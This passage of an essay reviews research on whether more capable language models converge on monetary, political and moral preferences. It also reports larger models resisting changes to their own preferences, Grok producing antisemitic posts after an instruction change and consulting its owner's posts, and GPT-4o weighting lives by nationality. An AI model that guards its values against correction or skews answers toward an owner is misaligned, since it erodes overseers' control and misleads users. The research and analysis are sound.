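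Later in 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute repeated the study with 13 newer models from nine developers. Bitcoin was still the most common choice for saving, but its share fell from 79.1% to 70.8%. The two models that chose it most often did so in 54 of 63 answers each, while the model that chose it least often did so in 25 of 63. For payments, the share choosing stablecoins rose from 53.2% to 73.5%. The biggest change was in setting prices, where fiat rose from 15.7% to 46.9% and overtook Bitcoin.

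The institute says that the new data confirm its earlier results. They do confirm the results on saving, but they provide no evidence that models choose Bitcoin more often as they improve. However, the second group has a different mix of developers, which might account for some of the fall.

### How much evidence 9,072 answers provide

The institute calls its 9,072 answers "controlled experiments", which makes the results sound more certain than they are. At a temperature of zero, a model should give the same answer every time, so changing the seed adds no information. Six of the reasoning models don't let users set the temperature or the seed, so their nine answers to each question are nine runs at the default settings.

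Bitcoin's share varied by only 0.6 percentage points between temperatures, from 48.1% to 48.7%. The institute takes this as confirmation that the preference is built into the models and isn't a product of chance. The small variation does show that the models answer consistently, but repeating an answer isn't further evidence that it is right.

Statisticians have a formula for how many independent answers a set of repeats is worth. If there are n answers in groups of m, and the answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, the set is worth about

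n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Here n is 9,072 and m is 9. If ρ were 0.9, which is an invented but plausible figure, the study would be worth about 1,106 answers. If the repeats were identical, it would be worth 1,008, which is one answer from each model to each question.

The models' agreement counts for even less because they aren't independent of one another. Versions of Claude share one company's training methods, and models from every company are trained on much of the same internet text. Blockworks points out that people have spent a decade filling the internet with explanations of how crypto resists censorship and preserves value. It calls the study "definitive evidence that the crypto community has successfully flooded the training data". "Definitive" is too strong, since models might also repeat an argument because it is a good one. But if all 36 models learned the argument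 from the same articles, their agreement is not 36 independent pieces of evidence for it.

### What the prompts ask for

Before each question, the institute gave the models a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. It told them that they had no loyalty to any currency and should judge each kind of money by its speed, cost, reliability, programmability, volatility and long-term ability to hold its value. The criteria also included censorship resistance, which means that nobody can block a payment, and counterparty risk, the danger that a bank or other institution fails to pay what it owes.

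Resistance to censorship and freedom from counterparties are among Bitcoin's main selling points, and Blockworks thinks that "crypto-coded terms" like these may have led the models towards their answers. The list does include volatility, which counts heavily against Bitcoin, and speed and cost, which often do too. But it leaves out things a central banker would probably mention, such as deposit insurance, interest, help from the courts after a theft, and whether people can pay taxes in the currency.

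Replacing the criteria is a form of the substitution test. Suppose a central bank told the same models to judge money by legal protection, stable prices, wide acceptance and interest. If they then chose bank deposits, the bank would have as much justification for claiming that AI prefers fiat as the institute has for its own claim.

Some of the questions steer models in the same direction as the prompt. The Bitcoin Policy Institute published all seven of its savings questions. One, titled "Sovereign Savings Without Intermediaries", asks for savings that depend as little as possible on any institution. Another asks for a store of value that will last 10 to 20 years without relying on any single institution surviving. A third asks for one that isn't tied to any country's monetary policy or banking system. With banks and governments ruled out, there is little left to choose except Bitcoin and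 gold, and an AI can't physically hold gold.

These three questions can't explain the whole result, however. Each produced 324 answers, so together they account for 972 of the 2,268 answers about saving. Bitcoin received 1,794 of the 2,268. Even if it received all 972, it also received at least 822 (63.4%) of the other 1,296. Those 1,296 answers came from more ordinary questions, including one about an emergency fund that has to hold its value and be quick to convert. So Bitcoin was the favourite for saving even when the question itself didn't exclude its rivals, at least among models given the system prompt.

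The institute concedes that the framing may have influenced the results and plans to test alternatives. The follow-up kept the original system prompt, so it can't show how much the wording matters. The institute also says, sensibly, that models' preferences don't predict real-world adoption and "indicate training data patterns, not prescriptive recommendations". But its main page carries the heading "AI Agents Will Demand Bitcoin Infrastructure", which is a prediction about real-world adoption, and advises policymakers to prepare for it.

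### The same assets under eight framings

In *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, Wenbin Wu (2026) of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance had nine models rank eight assets: dollar cash, a bank deposit, a US Treasury bill (a short-term loan to the American government), gold, Bitcoin, the cryptocurrency Ethereum, a fund of American shares, and housing. Each model ranked them about ten times under each of eight framings, with the assets listed in random order. A rank of 1 is the best and 8 the worst.

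| Framing | Bitcoin's mean rank | How often it beat Treasury bills |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous economic agent | 1.20 | 100.0% |
| Crisis or capital controls | 1.51 | 96.6% |
| Investment return | 3.02 | 88.6% |
| Diversifying a portfolio | 3.10 | 69.0% |
| Medium of exchange | 3.57 | 90.0% |
| Reliable money | 5.01 | 10.1% |
| Store of value | 5.38 | 19.1% |
| Reserve asset | 6.11 | 1.1% |

In Wu's study, models ranked Bitcoin in the bottom half on average as a store of value, but the institute's models chose it for that use 79.1% of the time. The studies differ in several ways. For example, Wu gave the models a fixed list, while the institute let them name anything. But Bitcoin rose almost to the top of Wu's list when the models ranked the options for an autonomous agent, which is the role the institute gave its models. The framing therefore probably explains much of the difference. Wu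 draws a similar conclusion and doesn't treat either result as the models' real preference.

Knowing a lot about cryptocurrency didn't make a model favour Bitcoin more consistently. Grok 4.3 leads a benchmark of expert cryptocurrency tasks, according to Wu, but it gave Bitcoin an average rank of 4.6 as reliable money. It ranked Bitcoin first every time as money for a crisis or for an autonomous agent.

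The best money to hold can depend on who is holding it, so this doesn't mean the models are confused. A pensioner in Ohio can open an insured bank account, while an AI agent usually can't open one in its own name. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave this reason in the institute's study, describing itself as "an agent without legal personhood" whose funds an intermediary might freeze. Someone under capital controls, which stop people from moving money abroad, also has a good reason to want Bitcoin. In both cases the models may be giving sound practical advice. If so, their answers support Hayes's claim that Bitcoin would be useful to machines in a certain position, but are little evidence on whether fiat money is a mistake. The advice might change if the law let AIs hold bank accounts.

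Wu also tested 11 models on a slightly different list, which included balances with PayPal and Alipay. All of them put Bitcoin in the bottom half as reliable money and as a store of value. When asked which asset would be best to hold for ten years, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro put Bitcoin first every time. A store of value and an asset to hold for ten years seem nearly the same, but perhaps the second phrase suggests investment, where Bitcoin's past gains count in its favour. In a direct choice between Bitcoin and a Treasury bill, every model chose the Treasury bill all five times.

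### Names and properties

The models might favour or reject Bitcoin because of its name, which is associated with years of enthusiasm and mockery, or because of its properties. Wu tried to separate the two. Each asset came with a profile of eight yes-or-no properties, such as whether it is legal tender and whether its supply is scarce. Wu replaced the names with labels such as "Instrument 1", swapped Bitcoin's profile with that of Treasury bills, or did both. Wu also gave Bitcoin's profile to an invented asset called "Bitstone".

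Hiding the names never moved Bitcoin by more than one place in Wu's analysis, and the direction varied between models. Bitstone ranked close to Bitcoin, with a mean rank of about 5.5 against Bitcoin's 4.9, although no model can have read articles praising Bitstone. The swap had a larger effect. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raised Bitcoin's mean rank from 5.1 to 3.0 and lowered that of Treasury bills from 3.1 to 6.5.

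Wu concludes that the name has little effect, but the results for individual models suggest that it matters somewhat more. With the names hidden, giving Bitcoin the Treasury bill's properties improved its mean rank across the nine models from 5.4 to 3.2. With the names visible, the same change improved it from 4.9 to 4.5. GPT-4.1 barely changed Bitcoin's rank when the name was visible, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked it lower. Models may give less weight to a profile that describes Bitcoin as backed by a government because it conflicts with what they learned about Bitcoin in training.

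Wu's profiles are slanted too. Wu marks Bitcoin as scarce and decentralised, but not as highly liquid or free of counterparties. It is denied the last property because many people keep their coins with an exchange. Wu calls such choices "deliberately conservative". A Bitcoin advocate would object that owners who hold their own keys depend on nobody, and that this is the whole point of Bitcoin. Whereas the institute's prompt lists the properties that Bitcoin's supporters care about, Wu's profile leaves out one of the best things they say about it. It would be useful to see the rankings with that entry changed.

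When the question was about reliable money, models tended to rank assets higher if they were legal tender, had government backing, were easy to sell or had a long history. They ranked scarce and decentralised assets lower. These properties often occur together, so Wu can't say how much each one matters separately. Still, a hard-money advocate would expect scarcity to raise an asset's rank, and among these models it was associated with a lower one.

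Wu also changed one model's preference by altering its internal activity. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, Wu found a pattern of activity that appears almost only when the text is about Bitcoin. In an exercise with 324 invented investors, the model normally put 8.5% of their money into Bitcoin. Strengthening the pattern raised this share to 13.7%, and pushing against the pattern lowered it to 3.9%. The same intervention changed the model's answers to only a few of 12 questions about economic philosophy.

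The intervention could therefore strengthen or weaken the model's preference for Bitcoin without retraining it or changing most of its economic outlook. The intervention is artificial, and Wu notes that it doesn't show that the model uses the pattern in ordinary choices. It also had little effect in a smaller version of Gemma. But it is a small example of a preference about money that someone can adjust without making the model better informed.

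### What a fair test would need

The best-supported finding across both studies is that models choose money according to the properties and situation researchers describe. Models choose Bitcoin very often when the saver is an AI agent on its own, and the follow-up suggests this is still true of newer models. A test of convergence has to check whether any preference remains when the description changes.

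*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) questions whether models have stable economic preferences at all. It argues that a model can reason well without choosing consistently, and finds that models' economic choices change with how the options are presented. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone who trades with it can take a little of its owner's money each time it goes round the circle. Researchers should check for stable preferences first, because unstable ones can't converge.

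They should then choose the models before seeing any results, and report all of them. The best comparison would be between models that differ in ability but had the same training text and post-training (the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves). Otherwise a difference between two models may only reflect their developers' different choices. The prediction should also be that models will increasingly agree. If intelligence leads models to choose hard money, the gap between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's should shrink as both improve.

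People who disagree about money, such as a Bitcoin advocate and a central banker, should each write instructions and questions, and every model should answer both sets. Some questions should put the agent in a different financial position, because the agent has no debt to repay or currency to issue in any of the institute's seven savings questions. If a model recommended scarce money even to an agent deep in debt, or to a government in a slump, it would be doing more than matching a currency to a customer's needs.

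The question of what to hold should also be kept separate from whether states should issue money, and neither study measured views on the latter. A financial adviser, for example, can recommend gold without wanting to bring back the gold standard.

Neither study involved real money. Blockworks compares the models to people who say they support local shops and then buy from Amazon. An agent with a real budget would have to look after its keys, pass identity checks and deal with sellers who only take dollars. Researchers could give agents small budgets and record what they spend and save, although this would partly measure which payment systems were easiest to use that year.

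The influence of Bitcoin's supporters and critics on the training text is harder to remove. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, published the design on 31 October 2008, so a model could be trained only on text from before that date, which contains no public debate about Bitcoin. Researchers could give the model a supporter's description of how Bitcoin works and, separately, a sceptic's, and ask each time what Bitcoin would be good for. The training text would still include a century of argument about the gold standard. But if more capable models of this kind chose Bitcoin more often under both descriptions, that would be much better evidence than anything in the 9,072 answers.

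## Whether language models share a political lean as they grow more capable

Researchers have tested language models' political views far more often than their monetary preferences, and most of the tests find a lean to the left. People who accept that finding disagree about its cause. Some think the lean comes from honesty and concern for other people, while others think an honest model would lose it.

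Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model has to lean left if its developers succeed in making it harmless and honest. To make a model harmless, developers train it to avoid hate speech, harassment and prejudice against social groups, which are central concerns of progressive politics. Conservatives tend to care about loyalty, authority and sanctity as well, and Hagendorff notes that the leading developers don't train models to honour these. Honesty adds to the lean because an honest model follows the best evidence, and people on the far right are more likely to reject the scientific consensus on climate change or vaccines. A model that gave both sides of those disputes equal weight would look neutral but be less truthful.

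Hagendorff also cites research that associates left-wing governments with less inequality, lower military spending and longer lives. If left-wing policies do prevent harm, a model that aims to prevent harm has a reason to support them.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, expects a model that cared only about truth to drop its political lean. Perkins (2024), in *Musk Reiterates Concerns ‘Extremely Dangerous’ Approach to AI*, reports his warning that big technology companies could put "political correctness" before "truth". On this view, developers add the lean. Musk also expects a truth-seeking model to be on humanity's side. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk says his TruthGPT AI is 'unlikely to annihilate' humanity* quotes his reason, that people are "an interesting part of the universe". According to Fortune (2023), he later said that a "maximally curious" AI would be pro-humanity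 because humanity is much more interesting than its absence.

The argument from curiosity has some merit. Human civilisation is the most complicated thing anyone has found, and a machine that destroyed it could never learn what people would have done next. But curiosity can also lead to harm, as when biologists kill many insects because they find them interesting. Wars and epidemics are interesting too, and a curious machine might want to run experiments that nobody would agree to join. Curiosity is also a final goal that xAI would have to give the machine, because the machine wouldn't acquire it just by being intelligent.

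Each of the two arguments from honesty predicts that a truthful model will give up the other side's errors. Hagendorff at least names some errors that people can check. A conservative could reply by pointing to several green parties' opposition to genetically modified food, despite broad scientific agreement that approved crops are safe to eat. An honest model would correct both sides, and its overall lean would depend on which side had made more mistakes on the questions in the test.

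The argument from harmlessness is easier to reverse. A conservative could argue that a harmless model must lean right, because crime, abortion and the breakdown of families cause harm. Hagendorff partly anticipates this, acknowledging that a critic could call the current focus on harm and fairness narrow. So a harmless model has to lean left only if its developers keep their current list of harms.

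### Whether bigger models lean further

The clearest evidence that the lean grows comes from Germany, where a public agency releases the Wahl-O-Mat before each major election. This tool compares voters' opinions with the parties' positions. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave a small set of open models the tool's 38 statements from the 2025 federal election, in German and in English. They converted each model's agreement with five parties into seats in an imaginary parliament, then averaged the seats' positions on a scale where the Left Party is −1, the Social Democrats −0.5, the Greens 0, the Christian Democrats 0.5 and the far-right AfD 1.

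Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) averaged 9% to the left. Those with 32 billion scored 14%, and the larger ones scored 22%. A parliament with 28 seats for the Left Party, 25 for the Social Democrats, 20 for the Greens, 17 for the Christian Democrats and 10 for the AfD would also score 22%.

The scale follows the seating order in the chamber, so a model that agreed only with the Greens would count as perfectly centrist, although Exler and colleagues describe the party as centre-left. The results for models above 32 billion parameters come only from Meta's Llama series.

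Another study found the same trend without asking models for their opinions. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news reports. Seven models, working in six languages, then judged whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the person named. The name shouldn't affect the answer, but the models tended to judge sentences more favourably when they named left-wing or centrist politicians than when they named politicians on the right. This bias was stronger in the roughly 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen, a Chinese model family, than in their small versions.

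Other studies find no such trend. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) found little difference between smaller and larger models in the Llama and Falcon families. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) had models summarise equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing news articles. The larger Gemma 3 models produced more right-leaning summaries than the smallest one. Small Qwen2.5 models leaned left, but the largest moved towards the centre-right.

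Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, provides the best evidence on recent models. He gave 66 of them a questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates also answer, and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members. Every model fell in a narrow region left of parliament's centre. He also used 12 pairs of models to look for a drift over time. Six had moved one way and six the other, so newer models don't seem to be moving further left.

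Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums, using the government's summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly every time. The other eight had tended to agree more with left-wing parties than right-wing ones on the questionnaire, but most of them sided with centrist parties in the referendums. Claude agreed most with the Green Liberals both times. The eight models' average agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, and with the centre-right FDP by only 6. Grok 4.20 voted yes on just three of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at nearly the same rate.

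Barmettler notes that some of this fall comes from reducing the possible answers from four to two. Memorisation may also explain some of it, because the referendums took place between 2021 and 2026 and the models' training data probably included many of the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority 47 times out of 48. Testing models on real proposals doesn't always remove the lean. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), models that predicted votes on parliamentary motions were still left-leaning or centrist, and showed a bias against right-wing conservative parties.

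These studies give much stronger evidence that models share a mild lean on questionnaires than that this lean grows with ability. If intelligence itself moved models to the left, it would be strange for the shift to appear in a German questionnaire but reverse in a news summary.

### Values that become more coherent

Models could also converge without moving left or right, simply by becoming more alike. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this in 23 models. They drew up 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then gave every outcome x a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that this formula matched the model's choices as closely as possible:

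P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If x's mean utility is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If a model's choices constantly contradict each other, no set of utilities fits them.

The formula fitted better as models improved. The most capable ones had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the cases tested. Models' utilities also grew more similar, including across developers. Most models clustered tightly on 150 proposals for American policy.

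This is probably the strongest evidence that capable models converge on values, and it counts against the view that models only repeat scattered opinions. But coherent values can still be bad. Using the same method, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life. No political movement defends that trade-off, and presumably nobody at OpenAI intended it. A preference can therefore be a stable part of a model's values and still be an accident of its training.

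### Moral dilemmas

Tests of moral judgement might show whether models are approaching a particular ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The largest recent one uses the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave the same kind of dilemma to 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters. He measured how much nine factors, such as age, legality and the number of people, affected each model's choices, and calculated the distance D between that pattern and the human average. With S for the number of parameters, he found

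D ∝ S<sup>−0.10</sup>

A model ten times larger is therefore about 21% closer to the human average, and one a thousand times larger is about twice as close. Size accounts for roughly half of the variation. An earlier paper, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), found that proprietary models, and open models above 10 billion parameters, were relatively close to human preferences.

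These models are approaching average opinion, which follows no single moral theory. In the original experiment, people tended to spare characters of higher social status, and neither a utilitarian nor a Kantian would approve of that as a principle. A moral realist who thinks the average person is mistaken should expect models to move away from average opinion again once they understand morality better than people do. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used another measure, the weight models give to values like care, fairness, loyalty and authority. On this measure, more capable models already differ more from a representative human sample, but they also differ more from one another, which they wouldn't do if they were all converging on the same moral truth.

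In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) tested versions of ChatGPT on two moral dilemmas. In the trolley case, you can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge case, you can save the five only by pushing someone into the trolley's path. More capable versions gave decidedly more utilitarian answers to both.

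*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the test with four OpenAI models and varied the wording. GPT-4o had seemed reluctant to divert the trolley because the question "Should I...?" triggered safety refusals. When asked whether diverting it was morally permissible, all four models tended to say yes, including the non-reasoning models. The footbridge result held up somewhat better. Reasoning models gave more utilitarian answers than the others, but they also often refused to answer or said that pushing the person was wrong.

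Studies of larger sets of models disagree about which moral theory the models favour, so utilitarians and Kantians can both find some evidence of convergence on their view. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found proprietary models more utilitarian and open ones more deontological, and another that found larger models often stuck to rules even when the consequences were bad. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that, within a single response, models mostly appealed to duties while working through a dilemma, then gave more weight to consequences when they explained their choice afterwards.

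### Truth, training text, post-training or the test

Four explanations could account for the shared political lean, and more than one may be right. The models might be learning that the left is correct, or they might be repeating the balance of opinion in their training text. Developers might add the lean in post-training, or the tests used to measure it might produce much of it.

The best evidence for the first explanation is a few years old and comes from *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024). The researchers studied reward models, which developers often use to score another model's answers during training. They trained reward models of three sizes to give high scores to true statements, using four datasets that covered material such as school science and facts from Wikipedia, and removed the little political content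 they found. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-wing and a right-wing view on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-wing statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually widened with model size.

Hagendorff cites this result, which fits the idea that truth has a political direction. The pattern across topics fits less well. The models rated left-wing statements higher on climate and energy, where there is a lot of relevant science, but also on labour unions, which school science doesn't cover. On taxes and the death penalty, they rated the right-wing statements higher. GPT-3.5 wrote all the pairs of statements, and perhaps its left-wing ones sounded more like an encyclopedia. Fulay and colleagues found that simple differences in wording didn't explain most of the effect, and they left the cause open.

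Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models from different companies converge on similar values mainly because developers train them on much of the same text. This overlap may also explain why national origin seems to matter so little. Barmettler found no difference between Chinese and Western models on the Swiss questionnaire. However, he also mentions research in which Chinese models favoured centralised government and Western ones favoured liberal democracy, and a Swiss questionnaire is unlikely to cover one-party rule.

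Exler and colleagues also found no clear effect of a model's country of origin, but they compared only two models, the Chinese DeepSeek R1 and the American S1. S1 is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so it is also based on a Chinese model.

The language of the question matters more. In the study of politicians' names, the bias was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. If the models had discovered which politicians deserve praise, translating the sentence shouldn't change the results much. The difference is easier to explain if they absorbed the attitudes of people who write in each language, though some models may also be less competent in Arabic.

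To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers can compare a base model, which has only learned from text, with the version that the developer has trained to follow instructions. Faulborn and colleagues did this for three model families, collecting 88,110 answers. The base models were close to the political centre and the instruction-trained ones were clearly to its left, but base models answer questions badly, so their positions are uncertain. The newer *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) found almost no difference between two versions of Qwen. On a scale where 100 is furthest left, the base version scored 25.7 and the instruction-trained version scored 26.1. Recent base models may have been trained on so many online chatbot conversations that they already express a chatbot's politics, which would make it hard to tell whether a lean comes from the training text or from post-training.

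The tests used to measure political lean are a serious problem. Many studies use the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz with little documentation of how its questions were chosen. Faulborn and colleagues show how much phrasing can matter. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse available work shouldn't expect society's support, which sounds right-wing. It also agreed that government should do more to ensure everyone is provided for, which sounds left-wing. One base model came out moderately left when asked for its opinion and far to the right when asked to "please respond".

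*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested models on 300 versions of the same quiz, varying features such as the language, the instructions and the order of the options. Most models still leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but these changes strongly affected each model's score. So the lean is probably real, but a single score doesn't reliably measure its size.

PoliticsBench tries to avoid quizzes by putting eight models through 20 role-plays on subjects such as forming a union at work. Each role-play presses the model harder over four stages. Three judges, versions of Grok, GPT and Claude, score the results from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Claude is both a judge and one of the models tested. Seven of the eight models averaged between +25 and +39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its answers varied so much that this rightward lean could be due to chance.

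The judges had political leanings too, scoring Khetan and Khetan's deliberately balanced answer at +15.5. Relative to that score, Claude's 24.8 is only about 9 points to the left and Grok is about 23 to the right. But the judges also gave a clearly left-wing answer +50.1 and a clearly right-wing one −62.3. Relative to the midpoint of those two scores, −6.1, Grok is almost exactly neutral and Claude is about 31 points to the left. Neither choice of zero is obviously correct, so whether Grok is right-wing or merely less left-wing than the others can't be determined from Khetan and Khetan's data.

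The most plausible explanation is that models pick up a broadly liberal outlook from their pretraining data and post-training, and that badly designed tests sometimes exaggerate it. Some of the lean must also come from models answering factual questions correctly, such as whether people are warming the climate. But accuracy can't easily explain the rest of the pattern, especially why answers change when someone rewords a question.

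### Changing a model's politics

If a model's political views followed from its ability, developers would find them hard to change without making the model less able. xAI's experience with Grok suggests that they are quite easy to change. Khetan and Khetan quote a version of Grok's standing instructions that tells it to pursue "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" when users try to force a partisan answer. In July 2025, xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the line, but later blamed other instructions given to the chatbot and said the underlying language model was not at fault.

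That explanation was convenient for xAI, but if it is right, the case is unusually clear evidence that a few sentences of text can greatly change the politics a model expresses without changing its knowledge or reasoning ability.

Grok's answers also depend partly on what it looks up. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reports that the researcher Simon Willison found Grok sometimes checked Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study in which the company Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University asked Grok and GPT whom to vote for in nearly 500 elections. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of them, drawing partly on conservative sources, while GPT leaned towards Democrats. When Grok couldn't search the web, it refused to choose in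 27 cases out of 30. The researchers also found extra instructions that users couldn't see in some of Grok's requests.

Versions of Grok have looked centre-left on a Swiss questionnaire, opposed to nearly all change in Swiss referendums, and Republican in American elections. GPT is about as capable and recommended the opposite in the American elections, so ability didn't determine which party a model recommended, though Musk could say that Grok's Republican recommendations come from seeking the truth.

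Unlike instructions, retraining changes the model itself. The researcher David Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to make two chatbots, one trained on left-wing magazines and authors and the other on right-wing ones. On political tests, the first gave left-wing answers and the second right-wing ones. Neither chatbot took much data or computing power to make.

Mazeika and colleagues tried to move a model towards the middle by simulating a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates on public questions, with members based on American census data. They then trained a small Llama model to share the assembly's preferences. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions it hadn't trained on, and its political bias visibly shrank. In open-ended questions it chose its highest-ranked option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%, so it still acted on its preferences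 nearly as often. This doesn't test general ability. A model that had changed sides but could still do mathematics and write software as well as before would be stronger evidence that political lean can change without loss of ability.

These cases give the orthogonality thesis limited support. At current levels of ability, people can get language models with much the same knowledge to give left-wing, right-wing or centrist answers. This may be easier with larger models, since *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that they kept assigned political characters more distinct. But most models did not become more authoritarian when told to play an authoritarian leftist, so present methods don't produce every position equally well.

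A defender of convergence can object that an actor who plays a fascist hasn't become one. This is a good objection to the evidence from instructions, which may change only the role a model plays, but it is weaker against retraining, because the Llama model's new preferences carried over to questions that weren't used in the retraining. Even so, giving consistent answers is not the same as having a final goal and pursuing it unprompted for years.

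### Reflection

The larger difficulty is that none of these models chose its politics by thinking about them. Smith and Parfit predicted agreement among thinkers who had considered all the arguments, which a chatbot that ticks "agree" in a fraction of a second has not done. A superintelligence could read the research on its own training, notice that it favours unions because of a quirk in a reward model, and decide whether to keep that view. Today's models can write about where their opinions come from, but those opinions usually don't change afterwards unless a developer retrains the models.

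Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rank futures in which their own preferences had reversed. The larger the model, the lower it ranked futures in which its strongest preferences had changed. If that tendency continued, a superintelligence might protect whatever politics its training had given it, much as Bostrom expects a machine to protect its final goals. But the models ranked short descriptions and had no chance to examine their preferences, so the result is only a hint about what reflection might do.

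Researchers could go further by giving a left-wing and a right-wing version of a strong model the same library, letting them argue for weeks, and allowing each to rewrite its own values. If the two ended up agreeing, they might have found the truth or returned to the outlook of the model they both came from. If they still disagreed, a believer in convergence could say they weren't yet intelligent enough.

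## Whether the arguments reflect their authors' projection

If today's language models can't show what a superintelligence would think, a prediction of its politics rests mostly on the author's judgement. Critics can point to projection, or using oneself as the guide to another mind, as an obvious explanation for why the prediction so often matches the author's own politics. Psychologists have measured projection onto shoppers, future voters, God and chatbots.

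### Guessing what other people think

In research described on the blog Data Colada, people guessed what percentage of others had bought laundry detergent. Those who had bought some guessed 69%, and those who hadn't guessed 29%. The right answer was 42%. Psychologists call this the false-consensus effect: people who do or believe something think it is more common than other people think it is. The name comes from *The “False Consensus Effect”* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977), which reports four studies. Participants also thought that a response like their own revealed little about someone's personality.

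*Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found that the effect tends to be larger for questions that leave more room for interpretation. "Would a superintelligence value freedom?" leaves a lot. A libertarian may picture a machine that opposes taxes, while a socialist may picture one that opposes landlords, and each may find the answer obvious.

People in a minority most overestimate how many others are like them. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a study of game-show contestants who guessed how many audience members knew the answer to a question. The few contestants who knew the answer to a hard question were especially likely to guess too high, although better guesses would have won them more money. Anarchists and Bitcoin advocates are minorities too, so one might expect them to project more than most, but part of this pattern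 is arithmetic. If 10% of people hold a view and everyone guesses 50%, the minority overestimates its support and the majority underestimates its own, even though both groups reason the same way.

People may overestimate how many others agree with them because they reason from the example they know best, themselves, rather than out of vanity. If they exaggerated agreement to justify their choices, the overestimate should be larger when they choose before guessing what others would choose. According to FORRT's *False Consensus Effect*, a 1985 meta-analysis found no evidence of this.

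A related idea, naive realism, is closer to the arguments about superintelligence. *The Belief in a Favorable Future* (Rogers, Moore and Norton, 2017) summarises it as three assumptions: I see the world objectively, other rational people must see it as I do, and anyone who disagrees is uninformed, irrational or biased. (This psychological claim is separate from moral realism, which allows that my own moral views may be wrong.) Authors usually imagine a superintelligence as informed, rational and unbiased, so someone who makes these three assumptions would expect it to share their views, even without a theory of how AI works.

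### People in the future

Rogers, Moore and Norton asked 254 Americans for their views on nine topics and for their forecasts of public opinion. Among people who wanted easier access to abortion, 91% predicted that more Americans would want this within 20 years. Only 47% of those who wanted access to be harder predicted the same. On every topic, most people expected opinion to move their way, from 64% on basketball to 91% on Donald Trump. The researchers call this the belief in a favourable future.

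The effect was larger than the false-consensus effect. In a second study, 602 online survey workers estimated current support for Trump among workers like themselves. His supporters put it at 49% and his detractors at 37%. When they predicted support a year ahead, the supporters said 57% and the detractors 29%, widening the gap from 12 points to 28. Participants still favoured their own side when they could earn an extra dollar for an accurate forecast.

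Rogers and colleagues had expected this for two reasons. Nobody can observe future opinions, so people have less evidence to correct their guesses. People also think their own views are true and that those who disagree will have time to discover this. Both reasons apply at least as well to a superintelligence, because nobody has observed one and authors expect it to be extremely good at discovering the truth.

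The effect also appears outside the United States. People in four countries predicted whether their fellow citizens would mostly be on the left, in the middle or on the right in 20 years. About 33% would be expected to pick their own position by chance. In Japan 73% did, in China 68% and in Britain 60%. In the Netherlands 45% did, but the researchers found no statistically clear link there between people's own politics and their forecasts.

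Another experiment tested whether the effect is strongest for views that people consider objective. In it, 277 people said whether they preferred Apple or Android phones. Some then wrote two or three sentences about why a sensible person might share their preference, and others about why a sensible person might prefer the rival. The first group rated the choice as more objective, averaging 50 on a 100-point scale, compared with 40 in the second group. In the first group, 85% predicted that their preferred system would be the more popular one in five years, compared with 70% in the second.

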